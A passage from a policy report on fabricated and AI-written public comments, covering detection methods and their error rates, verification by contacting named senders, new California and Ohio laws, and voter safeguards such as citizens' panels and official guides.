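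Matching shows that somebody organised a set of letters, but not whether the letters are fabricated. Ten thousand identical letters may come from ten thousand union members who clicked a link and agreed with the text. Better software won't fix this problem, because a lawful mass comment campaign and a fabricated one can look exactly alike.

### Timing, addresses and volume

The way comments were submitted can also offer clues that they were fabricated. A presentation published by the State of Oklahoma advises agencies to monitor network traffic for bursts of submissions. The shared CiviClick address at South Coast and the pipeline emails sent at three in the morning are similar clues.

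All of these patterns can have innocent explanations. An advocacy group's email to its members can cause a burst of comments within an hour, and colleagues in one office may share an internet address. Someone who wants to avoid notice can also spread the comments out. The Medicaid website eventually blocked Weiss's computer, but it had already accepted 897 of his comments, and it accepted the other 104 from other addresses.

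A large number of comments is a weaker sign of fabrication than it used to be. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted about 279,000 published comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Dockets with thousands of comments, once rare, are becoming more common.

Until September 2026, anyone could also inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without writing extra comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that the form asked people who attached a file how many others it represented, and the site added whatever number they gave. One test entry raised a docket's count from 310 to over a million. The government has since removed the question. News outlets reported in July that the proposed rule on federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments, but the actual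 number was just over 164,000, which was still more than the roughly 50,000 that seemed likely at the time.

### Software that looks for machine writing

A detector is trained on examples of human and machine text, then scores each new text by how closely it resembles the machine examples. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold score at which it flags a text. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more text written by people.

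Detectors of AI-written text can fail when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of LLMs rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on the same version it was checking typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. One trained only on earlier versions from the same company caught about 95% in most cases, but only 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detectors failed where a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of its predecessors.

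Running all 23 detectors together caught nearly every rewrite, but it also wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% to 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. Pangram retired that version soon after the test, so the current one may do better.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found Pangram more reliable on reviews of scientific papers. The study of petitions used a combination of detectors and gives the only false-alarm figure here for anything like a public comment:

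| Test | Type of text | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram | Scientific abstracts | 0.02% | 6.5% to 79.8% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, 23 detectors together | Scientific abstracts | 11.9% | 1.4% for the newest model |
| *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Pangram | Peer reviews | 0% | Under 10% |
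| *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, combined detectors | Online petitions | Up to 9.4% | Not measured |

The petition figure is the share flagged among petitions written before the platform had its AI tool. If some of those writers used another AI system, the true false-alarm rate was lower.

Good detectors also disagree with one another. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human-written, so an agency using GPTZero instead of Pangram would have reached a different conclusion about more than a fifth of them.

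Public comments are probably harder to classify than abstracts or news. Many are only a sentence or two long, which gives a detector little text to analyze. The study of peer reviews found that detectors also label some human writing as AI-generated when the author used an LLM to polish it. That would affect residents who ask a chatbot to correct their English. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for a recent version of Pangram excludes AI translations and warns of errors when software extracts text from PDFs. Some residents will write in Spanish and have an LLM translate, and commenters on federal rules often attach PDFs.

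### Watermarks

The company that runs an LLM could mark the text it generates so that software can recognise it later. Kreps and Kriner reported soon after GPT-4's release that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were experimenting with statistical watermarks, which are patterns in word choice that a reader wouldn't notice.

In one common watermark design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups, and the model slightly favours one of them. Suppose the model picks favoured words 70% of the time, while a person who doesn't know the key picks them half the time. A 200-word letter would then contain about 140 favoured words if the model wrote it and 100 if a person did. That difference is more than five standard deviations, so a person would be very unlikely to reach 140 by chance. In a 20-word comment the expected numbers are 14 and 10, and a person would reach 14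 or more by chance about 6% of the time.

Some AI models add a pattern to their text that marks it as machine-written, but rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and anyone can avoid it by using a model that doesn't add one. Files can also carry a label recording which program made them, but the label is lost when someone pastes the text into a comment box. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the comment.

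### How much of a docket is machine-written

Available estimates of the share of comments written by AI range from almost none to nearly a third. In February 2026, the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reported on 144 comments in two FCC proceedings, one on telephone networks and one on satellites. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 131 of them as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. In one satellite company's filing, the sections on the company's own circumstances looked human-written, while several of the more routine sections that followed looked AI-assisted.

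Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes was Likely AI*, found far more suspected AI comments on a Department of Education docket about student aid, where a detector flagged 215 of 707. Lambert works for Originality.ai, which makes the detector and has an interest in a high figure. The analysis gives no error rate. If the detector caught 90% of AI comments and wrongly flagged 10% of human ones, the true share would be about 26%.

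The analysis also left out 417 comments under 100 words. If people wrote all of those, the flagged share of the whole docket falls to 19%. Part of the remaining gap between the two studies may be real, because companies and trade groups sent most of the FCC comments and often have lawyers to write them.

Estimates for other kinds of text fall between these extremes. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that about 18% of the text in US financial consumer complaints was LLM-assisted in late 2024. They estimated the share for the whole collection without classifying individual complaints, which is safer when nobody needs to know which complaints were LLM-assisted. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports signs of AI writing on one in ten randomly sampled webpages.

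*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand for a government service to AI. The cases include surges in comments on environmental reviews in Germany and on energy policy in Japan. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers don't claim to have measured how much AI contributed to any of them.

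### A third of the flags are wrong

Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Even a fairly accurate detector would misclassify many comments.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 comments on a docket are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 machine-written comments and 45 of the 900 that people wrote. A third of the 135 flagged comments were therefore written by people.

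The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common machine writing is. If only 20 of the 1,000 comments are machine-written, the same detector flags 18 of them along with 49 written by people, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. Officials who run it on every docket, even where they have no reason to suspect machine writing, would mostly flag comments that people wrote.

A stricter detector is less likely to flag real people's comments by mistake, but it misses more fabricated ones. If Pangram did as well on public comments as it did on Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, an agency using it would catch about 20 of 100 machine-written comments and would probably flag nobody by mistake. That could be enough to show that a docket deserves a closer look, but the other 80 would go undetected.

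A federal agency would take a risk by discarding comments flagged as fabricated, even if every flag were right, because a court may still expect the agency to answer any serious point in them.

### What a perfect detector would miss

Suppose a docket contains 100 AI-written comments, and a detector can tell without error whether AI wrote a comment. Residents asked a chatbot for help with 70 of the comments and signed the results. The other 30 carry the names of people who never agreed to them. The docket also has 50 copies of a form letter that a consultant wrote without AI and submitted in people's names without their knowledge. The detector flags all 100 AI-written comments, 70 of which are real, and finds only 30 of the 80 fabricated ones.

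A detector of LLM-written text would have flagged none of the nearly 18 million fake comments on the 2017 net neutrality docket, because none came from an LLM. But it would flag the Technology Policy Institute's post about AI in FCC comments, which the institute discloses Claude wrote entirely from its researchers' prompts and data.

Checking names against voter rolls, as the reporter did with the Ohio solar comments, is a more direct way to tell whether comments are fabricated. It can expose invented people, but it misses comments that use a real resident's name without permission. Finding those requires asking the residents whether they submitted the comments.

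### Asking the senders

Takemura reports that staff at the South Coast air district contacted 172 people whose names were on emails opposing its heater rules. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent the emails and three said they knew nothing about them. The district concluded, correctly, that it couldn't tell whether the whole batch was authentic.

Three denials among five people is 60%, but with such a small sample, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, a sample of five would include three or more denials only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare. Out of 20,000 emails, that interval means between about 3,000 and 19,000 emails sent without the named senders' knowledge.

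Even that range assumes that the five were a random sample of everyone who supposedly wrote, which is doubtful because 167 others didn't answer. The share of the 172 who hadn't sent their letters would be under 2% if all 167 had sent theirs, and about 99% if none had. Someone whose name a stranger has used may be angry enough to reply at once, or may delete a puzzling message about water heaters, and an invented person can't reply at all.

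A larger mailing wouldn't solve the problem. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 answers from a random sample. At South Coast's 3% response rate, the district would have to contact about 13,200 people to get that many, and it would still know nothing about the 97% who didn't reply.

A board would do better to draw 200 names at random and pursue them with phone calls, letters and visits. Suppose 160 people answer and 32 of them deny sending a comment. The denial rate among those who answered is 20%, with a sampling margin of error of about 6 points either way. The rate in the full sample of 200 lies between 16% and 36%, depending on how the other 40 would have answered. That range is wide, but the board could still use it, because it would know that at least roughly one in seven people denied sending the comment in their name and that most had probably sent theirs.

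The answers would also depend on how the district worded its questions. Some people forget a form they filled in months ago, as Williams suggested about the pipeline emails in North Carolina. Others remember ticking a box but never saw the letter. Staff should show each person the text and ask separately whether they sent it, whether they gave anyone permission to send it, and whether they agree with it. Staff could also put these questions to people who had both written and spoken in person at a hearing, to learn how often genuine senders forget. If 5% of them denied sending their own letters, a similar rate among the suspicious emails would not suggest that those were fabricated.

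Detecting fabrication takes far fewer answers than measuring how much there is. If 10% of the letters are fabricated, a random sample of 30 listed senders who all answer truthfully has a 96% chance of including at least one who denies writing the letter. A county commission could call 30 people in a day or two, and a board with only 85 letters could try to reach every sender.

Such calls are most useful before a vote. In March 2026, nine months after South Coast's board rejected the heater rules, the district's executive officer told the board that staff were considering a "more aggressive" way to check the emails.

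## Verification, disclosure and penalties for public comments

Agencies can also check comments as they arrive, instead of months after a vote, and legislatures can punish people who fabricate them. But safeguards against false names may not reveal hidden sponsors, and those aimed at AI-written text may flag residents who only used AI to correct their spelling.

### Checks on arrival

Officials can ask a commenter for anything from a mouse click to a driving licence:

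| Check | Cost | What it can stop | What gets past it | Real people it may put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs | Little for the agency, seconds for the commenter | Simple programs that fill in forms | People typing false names, and better programs | Some people with disabilities |
| Link sent to an email address | Almost nothing per comment | Invented addresses and strangers' real ones | Anyone who controls the addresses | People who miss the message |
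| Code sent to a phone | Perhaps a few cents per comment | Anyone without a large supply of phone numbers | Rented numbers | People who won't share their number |
| Account on a secure portal | Software, security and help for users | Some repeat comments by one person | Anyone with several email addresses | People commenting for the first time |
| Proof of identity | The most, since the agency must also protect the documents | Invented people and most impersonators | Stolen documents | People without documents, or who fear reprisals |

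None of these checks reveals who paid for a campaign or detects machine-written text. A CAPTCHA may keep a program from submitting a comment, but a person can still paste in one that AI wrote.

The campaigns aimed at South Coast, the Bay Area district and Forsyth County all used email, so a CAPTCHA on a web form would not have affected them. A board could reply to each email with a confirmation link, but this works only if the resident receives it. Several of the South Coast emails came from a single CiviClick address, so the link would have gone to the company.

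Confirmation links can increase the share of fabricated comments in a count. Suppose a board receives 1,000 genuine comments and 200 fabricated ones, and a fifth of the genuine senders never click the link. If the fabricated comments use strangers' addresses and no stranger clicks, 800 comments remain, all genuine. But if the fabricator controls the addresses and clicks every link, the fabricated share rises from 17% to 20%. A board should therefore still read unconfirmed comments for their arguments and treat a confirmed total with some caution.

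Volunteers have checked submitted comments by phoning the supposed senders. Ohio's Oil and Gas Land Management Commission received letters urging it to lease state land for drilling. Appalachian Voices' *Fraud Allegations in Ohio Public Lands Fracking Controversy* reports that a dozen volunteers from Save Ohio Parks, which opposes the drilling, called 735 of the phone numbers on the letters and reached 115 people, 98 of whom denied having sent one.

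That is 85% of the people who answered, but only 13% of the numbers called. If the denials are true, more than one letter in eight was false, even if everyone the volunteers didn't reach had written theirs. The callers had a stake in the answer, so it would have been sensible for officials to repeat the calls. At five minutes each, 735 calls would have taken only about 61 hours, or roughly five hours per person with the same number of callers.

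Allison Russo, the leader of the Ohio House Democrats, asked the natural resources department to go further and verify every letter, delete those it could not verify from the public record and give them to the attorney general, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Leader Russo Calls for Investigation Into Stolen Identities Used for Fraudulent Letters*. If officials had reached no more people than the volunteers did, they would have kept at most 17 of the 735 letters, even though many of the 620 people who didn't answer may have written theirs. Deletion would also take the evidence away from reporters and the public, which the department could avoid by moving unverified letters to a labelled part of the record.

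California state senator Christopher Cabaldon told colleagues at a hearing about biometric technology for checking that commenters are human without learning their names, though he did not endorse it (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2026, hearing transcript). Such a check could make it harder for one person to pose as thousands, but it would not show whether a commenter lived in the district or had signed with their own name.

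### SB 1159

Cabaldon was at the hearing to present SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The law changes seven California statutes, including those on open meetings, public records, state rulemaking and environmental review. In each, it excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from "person" and similar terms for those who may deal with the government. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026.

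If an AI agent emails a city council on its own initiative, the council does not have to treat the message as public comment. Cabaldon also imagined lifelike AI-generated speakers that keep rejoining a video meeting under new names, and said the clerk would not have to hear them all. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that no agency had been treating AI systems as people, so it was unclear what this part of the law would change.

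People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person." That covers a resident who asks a chatbot to draft one letter, but probably not someone who sends 500 AI-written emails about one housing development, as a resident of the English Midlands did. The law sets no numerical limit, so officials must decide where ordinary participation ends. It also doesn't specify what they may do with the excess comments.

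SB 1159 also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a person appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. This is the part of the bill aimed at fabricated comments, but it has no penalty and names no one to enforce it. Cabaldon told the Senate committee in March that there was "nothing to enforce," but legislators did not add the ban until June. A prosecutor might try to enforce the ban through California's unfair competition law, which lets the state sue businesses over practices that other statutes forbid.

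The law allows agencies to check for AI with tools that large AI companies must provide under an earlier statute. According to the Assembly committee's description of that statute, each company's tools detect audio, images and video made by its own systems. They might identify a synthetic speaker at a video meeting, but they would not help an agency check the text of 20,000 emails.

### AB 1736

California's other new law doesn't mention AI, and it defines the offence better. Since 1974 the state's Political Reform Act has barred lobbyists from creating a false appearance of public support for, or opposition to, a proposed state law or regulation. It also bars them from sending officials messages in the name of an invented person, or of a real person without their consent. The Legislature applied these rules to lobbying firms in 1985.

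According to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), companies and organisations that hire lobbyists could still run such a campaign themselves without breaking the act, as long as no lobbyist or lobbying firm was directly involved. AB 1736, signed on July 13, 2026, closes that gap. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026), covers almost exactly what this report calls a fabricated comment, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A violation is a misdemeanour, and the act also provides for civil and administrative penalties.

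The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the act, sponsored the bill. But it has seldom used its existing powers. The Assembly Committee on Elections found only one enforcement action under the rules on deceptive lobbying, in 2012, when the FPPC fined a lobbying firm and a lobbyist $2,000 over a message sent to the Legislature in the name of a coalition that did not exist.

That fine was for a single communication, so the penalty for thousands of false letters could be much higher. If the total were still $2,000, a campaign of 20,000 letters would be fined 10 cents per letter, about a fifth of what Broadband for America paid per comment in 2017. The New York settlements, which totaled about $5 million, are a more serious deterrent.

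AB 1736 does less about hidden sponsors. If a company pays for a campaign but every sender is real and agrees with the letter, it is hard to call the public support fictitious. According to California's FPPC, an organisation that employs lobbyists must also report its other payments to influence state decisions, with some exceptions. Officials might learn from these lobbying reports who paid for a letter campaign, but perhaps only after voting.

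### Applying the laws to South Coast

| California rule | False identity | Hidden sponsor | Machine-written text | Local bodies covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1159's ban | Only if someone used AI for the deception | No | Not if a real person sent it as their own | Yes |
| AB 1736 | Yes, with or without AI | Not if the senders are real and consent | No | No |
| Reports of lobbying payments | No | Often, after the fact | No | No |

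If these laws had been in force in June 2025, they probably would not have applied to the campaign against the heater rules. A prosecutor using SB 1159 would have had to show that someone knowingly used AI to invent residents' participation. The three denials the district collected are evidence of false identity but not of AI use, which CiviClick denies.

SB 1159 defines AI broadly, and CiviClick's software for predicting who will respond might qualify, even though choosing whom to contact is different from faking their answers. A firm that copied names from a database into a form letter, as the lead generators did in 2017, would not break SB 1159.

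AB 1736, by contrast, would cover a false name however the email was written, but the Political Reform Act's lobbying rules apply to lobbying of the Legislature and state agencies, not of cities, counties or other local bodies. A regional air district almost certainly counts as local, as does a school board. If the same emails had gone to a state agency, the existing rules would already have applied to California Strategies, the lobbying firm where Matt Klink is a partner, and AB 1736 would have extended them to any client that employed lobbyists. Investigators would still have had to prove that residents had not consented.

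The mismatch may have arisen because legislators were told that the problem was AI. Supporters of SB 1159 testified that an AI platform had generated the South Coast comments, but nobody has established that. AB 1736's author blamed bots for all 22 million net neutrality comments, although that law's wording doesn't depend on the claim.

California could fix much of this by applying AB 1736's wording to local agencies and specifying who enforces it there. A separate rule could require companies that send comments in bulk to name the client and explain how each sender gave consent. Under such a rule, South Coast's board would have known before the vote who was paying for the emails, even if all 20,000 senders were genuine.

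### Anonymity and wrong guesses

Two civil liberties groups, the First Amendment Coalition and Oakland Privacy, opposed SB 1159, mainly because they worried that officials would have to guess who was human. Under the Brown Act, California's open-meeting law for local bodies, people can comment under an alias or without giving their name or address. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not accurately tell real comments from fake ones without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that a city could declare someone an AI and then ignore their records request or leave their comment out of the record.

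The coalition also defended AI as a research tool that can draft and send requests when a reporter or academic wants the same records from every city in the state. Both groups argued that agencies could already ask people to narrow excessive requests.

Supporters described the burden on small city halls. Cabaldon, who represents several cities of fewer than 10,000 people, asked what one of them could do if it received 30,000 automated comments two days before a meeting, along with three or four from real residents. Michael Silva, vice mayor of Vacaville, said his city clerk has ten days to answer a records request, and that answering automated requests delays her replies to journalists and residents.

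The June amendments only partly met the objection about research tools. They make clear that people can use AI for their own comments and requests, but a journalist who sends hundreds of requests still depends on officials considering that number ordinary. The amendments did not address the risk that officials will guess wrong. In March, Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares had asked whether a city that wrongly discarded a resident's comment might violate the First Amendment. Cabaldon agreed that this was a central question, asking "what happens to the 1%" if a city is right 99% of the time.

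If a city received 30,000 automated comments and four residents' letters, a filter that was right 99% of the time would seem to work fairly well. It would cut the automated comments to about 300, with a 4% chance of losing at least one of the letters. But detectors of AI-written text are far less reliable than that, and they flag comments from residents who had help with their writing. The final law has no standard for deciding who is human, and no appeal for someone whose comment an official has thrown out. Cities could reduce the harm by publishing the comments they set aside and letting people claim their own.

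A resident who fears her employer may sign a letter with an invented name, and if officials required identification, they might never learn a true and useful fact it contains. But if they counted every alias as a person, one resident using 34 aliases would be counted 34 times. Officials can avoid both problems by considering the content of anonymous comments but leaving them out of any tally.

### Advice to federal agencies

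The Administrative Conference of the United States took a milder approach in 2021 with a nonbinding recommendation. It suggests tools such as reCAPTCHA and software that groups duplicate comments. It also encourages agencies to be clearer about which comments would help them most, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), an essay by one of the conference's attorneys.

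Participants at the conference all agreed that using other people's names was wrong, but they did not settle whether mass comments were valuable. Some suggested that mass letters could show whether people were likely to comply with a rule. A few thought comments from bots could be useful, since bots might find broken links and incorrect legal citations in a proposed rule.

Advocacy groups feared that the advice would discourage honest campaigns. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* welcomed a late draft's effort to separate real comments from fake ones, but expressed concern that the draft might still portray mass comments as a disruption.

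Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports a recommendation that agencies welcome identical comments as a single comment with many signatures. This format would suit an honest campaign well. Staff would have one letter to read, and officials could see that the signers had acted together. But the signatures could still be false, and the group that filed the letter might not be the one that paid for it. A sponsor who wants the campaign to look spontaneous has little reason to use this format as long as thousands of separate letters impress officials more.

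Federal agencies still rely mostly on sorting comments after they arrive. The recent fix to Regulations.gov made its comment totals more accurate but did not make the names on comments more reliable. Identity checks are less useful to an agency than to a school board that counts emails, because the agency may have to answer a serious point even when the name on the comment is false.

### Proposals in Ohio

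False names have appeared in Ohio disputes over drilling and solar power, but two of the state's AI bills would do little about them. LegiPlex's *Ohio 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* lists House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It also lists Senate Bill 163, which advanced in May 2026 and would require watermarks on AI-generated products and ban identity fraud that uses a replica of a person. That ban would presumably cover a cloned voice, but probably not a stranger's name typed at the bottom of an email.

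Neither bill would clearly have applied to the comments on the Crossroads Solar project. Suspicious comments kept coming after the developer began testifying about them, and Canary Media found seven more in the docket by the end of January 2026. Catherine Turcer, who runs the good-government group Common Cause Ohio, told Kowalski that the problem needs to be addressed.

Even without a new law, the state's siting board could ask commenters on a project to confirm an email address and say which township they live in, then call a random sample of them before the hearing. In the Crossroads case, the developer did the checking, so the board had to rely on figures from a company that wanted the permit.

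### Arguments and opinions

Even with better checks, comments would be a poor measure of public opinion. People who comment don't represent the public, even when all of them are real, and a sponsor can make them less representative by recruiting only one side. Officials could use comments to learn facts and arguments, and measure opinion in some other way.

Heidi Gorovitz Robertson, a law professor at Cleveland State University, proposed something close to this after the Crossroads decision. Kowalski reports Robertson's view that regulators should ask whether an objection has a factual basis and whether the developer's plans already deal with it, then decide whether what remains justifies refusing a permit. For example, the board cited doubts about whether sheep would graze around the panels, since the company had signed no contracts with farmers. One letter would have been enough to get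 those doubts checked. The company had already committed to grazing in its application, and its vice president said this would become a condition of the permit.

This approach removes much of the reward for fabrication, but a commenter can still gain by inventing a flooded basement or a sick child. Staff should therefore verify any personal claim that could affect the decision.

An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public views more seriously, and that the millions of comments on some rules suggest people are eager to take part. That eagerness is a good reason to measure public opinion properly, but a docket is a poor way to do it because people without strong views rarely comment.

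A random-sample survey gives everyone a known chance of being asked, and nobody can add to the total by sending more emails. About 400 answers would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, whether the survey covers a county or all 17 million people in the South Coast district. The agency should draw the names itself, from addresses or voter records, because an online poll open to anyone has the same weakness as a comment form. Low response is still a problem, as it was when the district contacted the people listed as senders.

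Surveys also have trouble measuring weak opinions. Many residents had probably never thought about heater rules, and their answers could depend on whether the question mentioned a ban on gas appliances or 2,500 early deaths. A good survey would try more than one wording and let people say they have no opinion. If half of them chose that answer, the board would learn something it couldn't learn from emails, however many it received.

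Citizen panels give people time to form a view. Officials pick residents at random, pay them to attend for several days, let them question experts and advocates from both sides, and ask for their conclusions. Paying 40 people $150 a day for three days would cost $18,000 before staff and a venue, which is reasonable for a regional air district but too much for most zoning disputes. A panel of 40 is also too small to measure opinion precisely, because its margin of error is about 15 points. Whoever chooses the experts can steer the result. A panel is most useful for finding out which arguments persuade ordinary people once they have heard the replies.

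In Morrow County, a survey of 50 residents would have been enough to test two conflicting claims about support for a solar farm. Opponents claimed that residents were against it by ten to one, a figure that did not hold up under cross-examination. The developer's count of comments put support at 44% in the three townships where the panels would go. In a random sample of 50 residents of those townships, the opponents' figure implies four or five supporters and the developer's implies 22. The board would still have needed the opponents' evidence to judge whether the project threatened anyone's drinking water, as some of them feared, because a survey could not have shown that.

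## Safeguards for voters on local measures

Checking commenters' names helps officials judge public comments, but it doesn't help a voter who gets a misleading leaflet about a school bond from a real group. Towns and states can give voters better information before the leaflet arrives, regulate some campaign messages, or hold the vote when turnout is higher. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from ordinary campaigns, so it shows only indirectly how well they would work against AI.

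### Guides with arguments from both sides

California and Oregon send voters official guides that print arguments for and against state measures. The averaging formula supports printing both, because a resident who has read equally credible arguments from each side holds her view more firmly, so a later one-sided leaflet changes it less.

A small town could produce a voter guide cheaply by asking a known supporter and a known opponent of a bond measure for 200 words each and mailing both statements to every voter. Officials who proposed the measure shouldn't write the case against it. If the town also posted the guide on its website, chatbots would have a reliable page to compare with false ones.

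Official guides can still be hard to use. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) points out that state officials often describe measures in technical language, and that their need to stay neutral can make the text less relevant to the decision. Oregon has tried having ordinary voters write part of the guide.

### The Citizens' Initiative Review

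Oregon began the Citizens' Initiative Review (CIR) in 2010. Organisers randomly select a panel of 20 to 24 registered voters, balanced to resemble the electorate. The panel spends four or five days on one ballot measure, questioning advocates from both sides and independent experts. It then writes a one-page statement with its main factual findings and the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

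A panel's statement gives a busy voter a shortcut, as an endorsement does. Gastil (2014) argues in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* that the statement is a better shortcut, because the voter follows people like herself who have studied the question. These statements may suit local measures especially well, since such measures have no party label and often no well-known group on either side.

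Gastil and colleagues pooled experiments on 13 reviews held in five states between 2010 and 2018. In the month before each election, researchers randomly chose which voters saw the statement, then asked all of them true-or-false questions about the measure. In total, 10,872 voters answered questions on 82 claims. Those who hadn't seen the statement got 44% of answers right. Seeing it raised the share of correct answers by about 10 points and lowered the share of wrong answers by about 8 points. The paper also reports that readers got about 60% right, but a 10-point rise from 44% gives 54%, which fits its other figures better.

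In some of the experiments, voters in the comparison group read the official guide:

| What voters read | Correct answers | Comparison group | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIR statement | 50% | Official guide | 44% |
| CIR statement and official guide | About 60% | Official guide | 49% |

The two rows cover different sets of measures, so the gap between 50% and 60% doesn't show what the official guide added.

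These gains are useful but small, with an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations. Oregon's first review produced no gain. Readers did significantly worse on three of the 69 claims with enough data to analyse separately, though none of those three results remained significant after correcting for the number of claims tested. Democrats and Republicans learned about equally. The largest increase was in answers that were both correct and confident, which is what a safeguard for voters with weak prior beliefs should produce.

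There is much less evidence on votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* describes an online experiment in which reading one of that year's statements changed how people intended to vote. Intentions on one measure are a weak basis for predicting results on others. A change in votes is also not necessarily an improvement, since a statement could mislead people by stressing the wrong argument.

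A statement's effect also depends on how many voters read it. Gastil and colleagues report that over 40% of Oregon voters seek it out when it appears in the pamphlet. If 40% of voters read it and their share of correct answers rises by 10 percentage points, the share across the electorate rises by about 4 points. The statement can't help voters who skip the pamphlet, and they may have the weakest prior views.

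All but one of the reviews named in the study concerned state measures, and the exception was on housing in the Portland area. Paying 24 panellists $150 a day for five days would cost $18,000, not counting staff and a venue. That is $4.50 per voter in a town where 4,000 people vote, but about $65 for each person who voted in Glocester. A county could hold panels only for its largest bonds and give voters in small towns just the two short arguments.

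All 13 reviews took place before ChatGPT existed, so the experiments can't show whether a voter who has read the statement resists an AI that argues for one side. Researchers could test this by repeating the Massachusetts experiment on Question 4 and giving half the participants a panel's statement first. Judging by the precision of the original result, about 1,600 people from the middle of the scale would be enough to detect a one-quarter reduction in the AIs' effect. The AIs should be free to attack the statement, as a real campaign would be.

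The panel has to finish before the state prints the pamphlet, so it can't answer a false claim that first appears in the last week before the vote.

### Chatbots that inform voters

A chatbot can answer voters' questions at any hour, including ones the voter guide doesn't cover. The best evidence that this helps is still Ash and colleagues' experiment with BallotBot. But BallotBot worked from California's official guide, an advantage that a general chatbot wouldn't have when asked about a sewer bond.

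*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot built around Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares users' opinions with parties' positions. Users liked being able to ask what a confusing statement meant. Their median rating was 5 on a 7-point scale, both for understanding politics better and for feeling more motivated to vote. But these ratings are self-reported, and people who already liked AI or often used chatbots reported learning more, which may reflect their enthusiasm as much as their knowledge. A true-or-false test like the one in the CIR experiments would measure learning better.

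A chatbot's bias is harder to test than its knowledge. A chatbot can give only true facts and still favour one side by choosing which to mention first. Because models persuade better when they rely on facts, a slanted selection in an apparently neutral answer could sway many people. Counting the arguments on each side wouldn't show whether an answer is biased, because one good argument can outweigh five poor ones.

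Even a large change in opinion isn't proof of bias, since accurate information that a bond would double a town's debt should change some supporters' minds. Testers therefore need a standard for how opinions ought to change. *DeliberationBench* (2026) is a benchmark for chatbots' influence on users' views, and its questions include whether local elections should use ranked-choice voting. For a particular measure, a citizens' panel could provide the standard. If the panel moved towards a no after hearing both sides for five days, and people who used the chatbot moved towards a yes, the chatbot's answers would be worth checking for bias.

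A town could combine the two by giving a chatbot the panel's statement and the bond documents and instructing it to tell voters when these don't contain the answer. Voters would get the panel's judgement and could still ask about their own tax bill. The town would need to publish the chatbot's instructions, because officials who want the bond to pass would otherwise control a persuasive tool that voters assume is neutral.

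### Labels on political advertisements

California's main rule on AI in political advertising is AB 2355, passed in 2024. Advertisements it covers must carry the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." The rule applies to images, audio and video created entirely by AI that a reasonable person would take for authentic. It also applies to real material that AI altered enough to give people a fundamentally different understanding of it. Cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count.

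The rule applies to local measures. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) refers to advertisements for or against ballot measures and amends the Political Reform Act, whose campaign rules apply to local as well as state committees. The FPPC has brought a case against a committee formed to support Measure A in Redding, though that case was not about AI labels.

In August 2026 the FPPC voted 4–0 for a regulation that makes the labeling rule more useful on ballot measures. *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* (Bainbridge and Norton, 2026) explains that a label is now required for a realistic picture of something that did not exist or happen. An invented photograph of a school roof falling in would need a label even if nobody appears in it, but a cartoon of the same roof would not.

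But several kinds of AI persuasion need no label:

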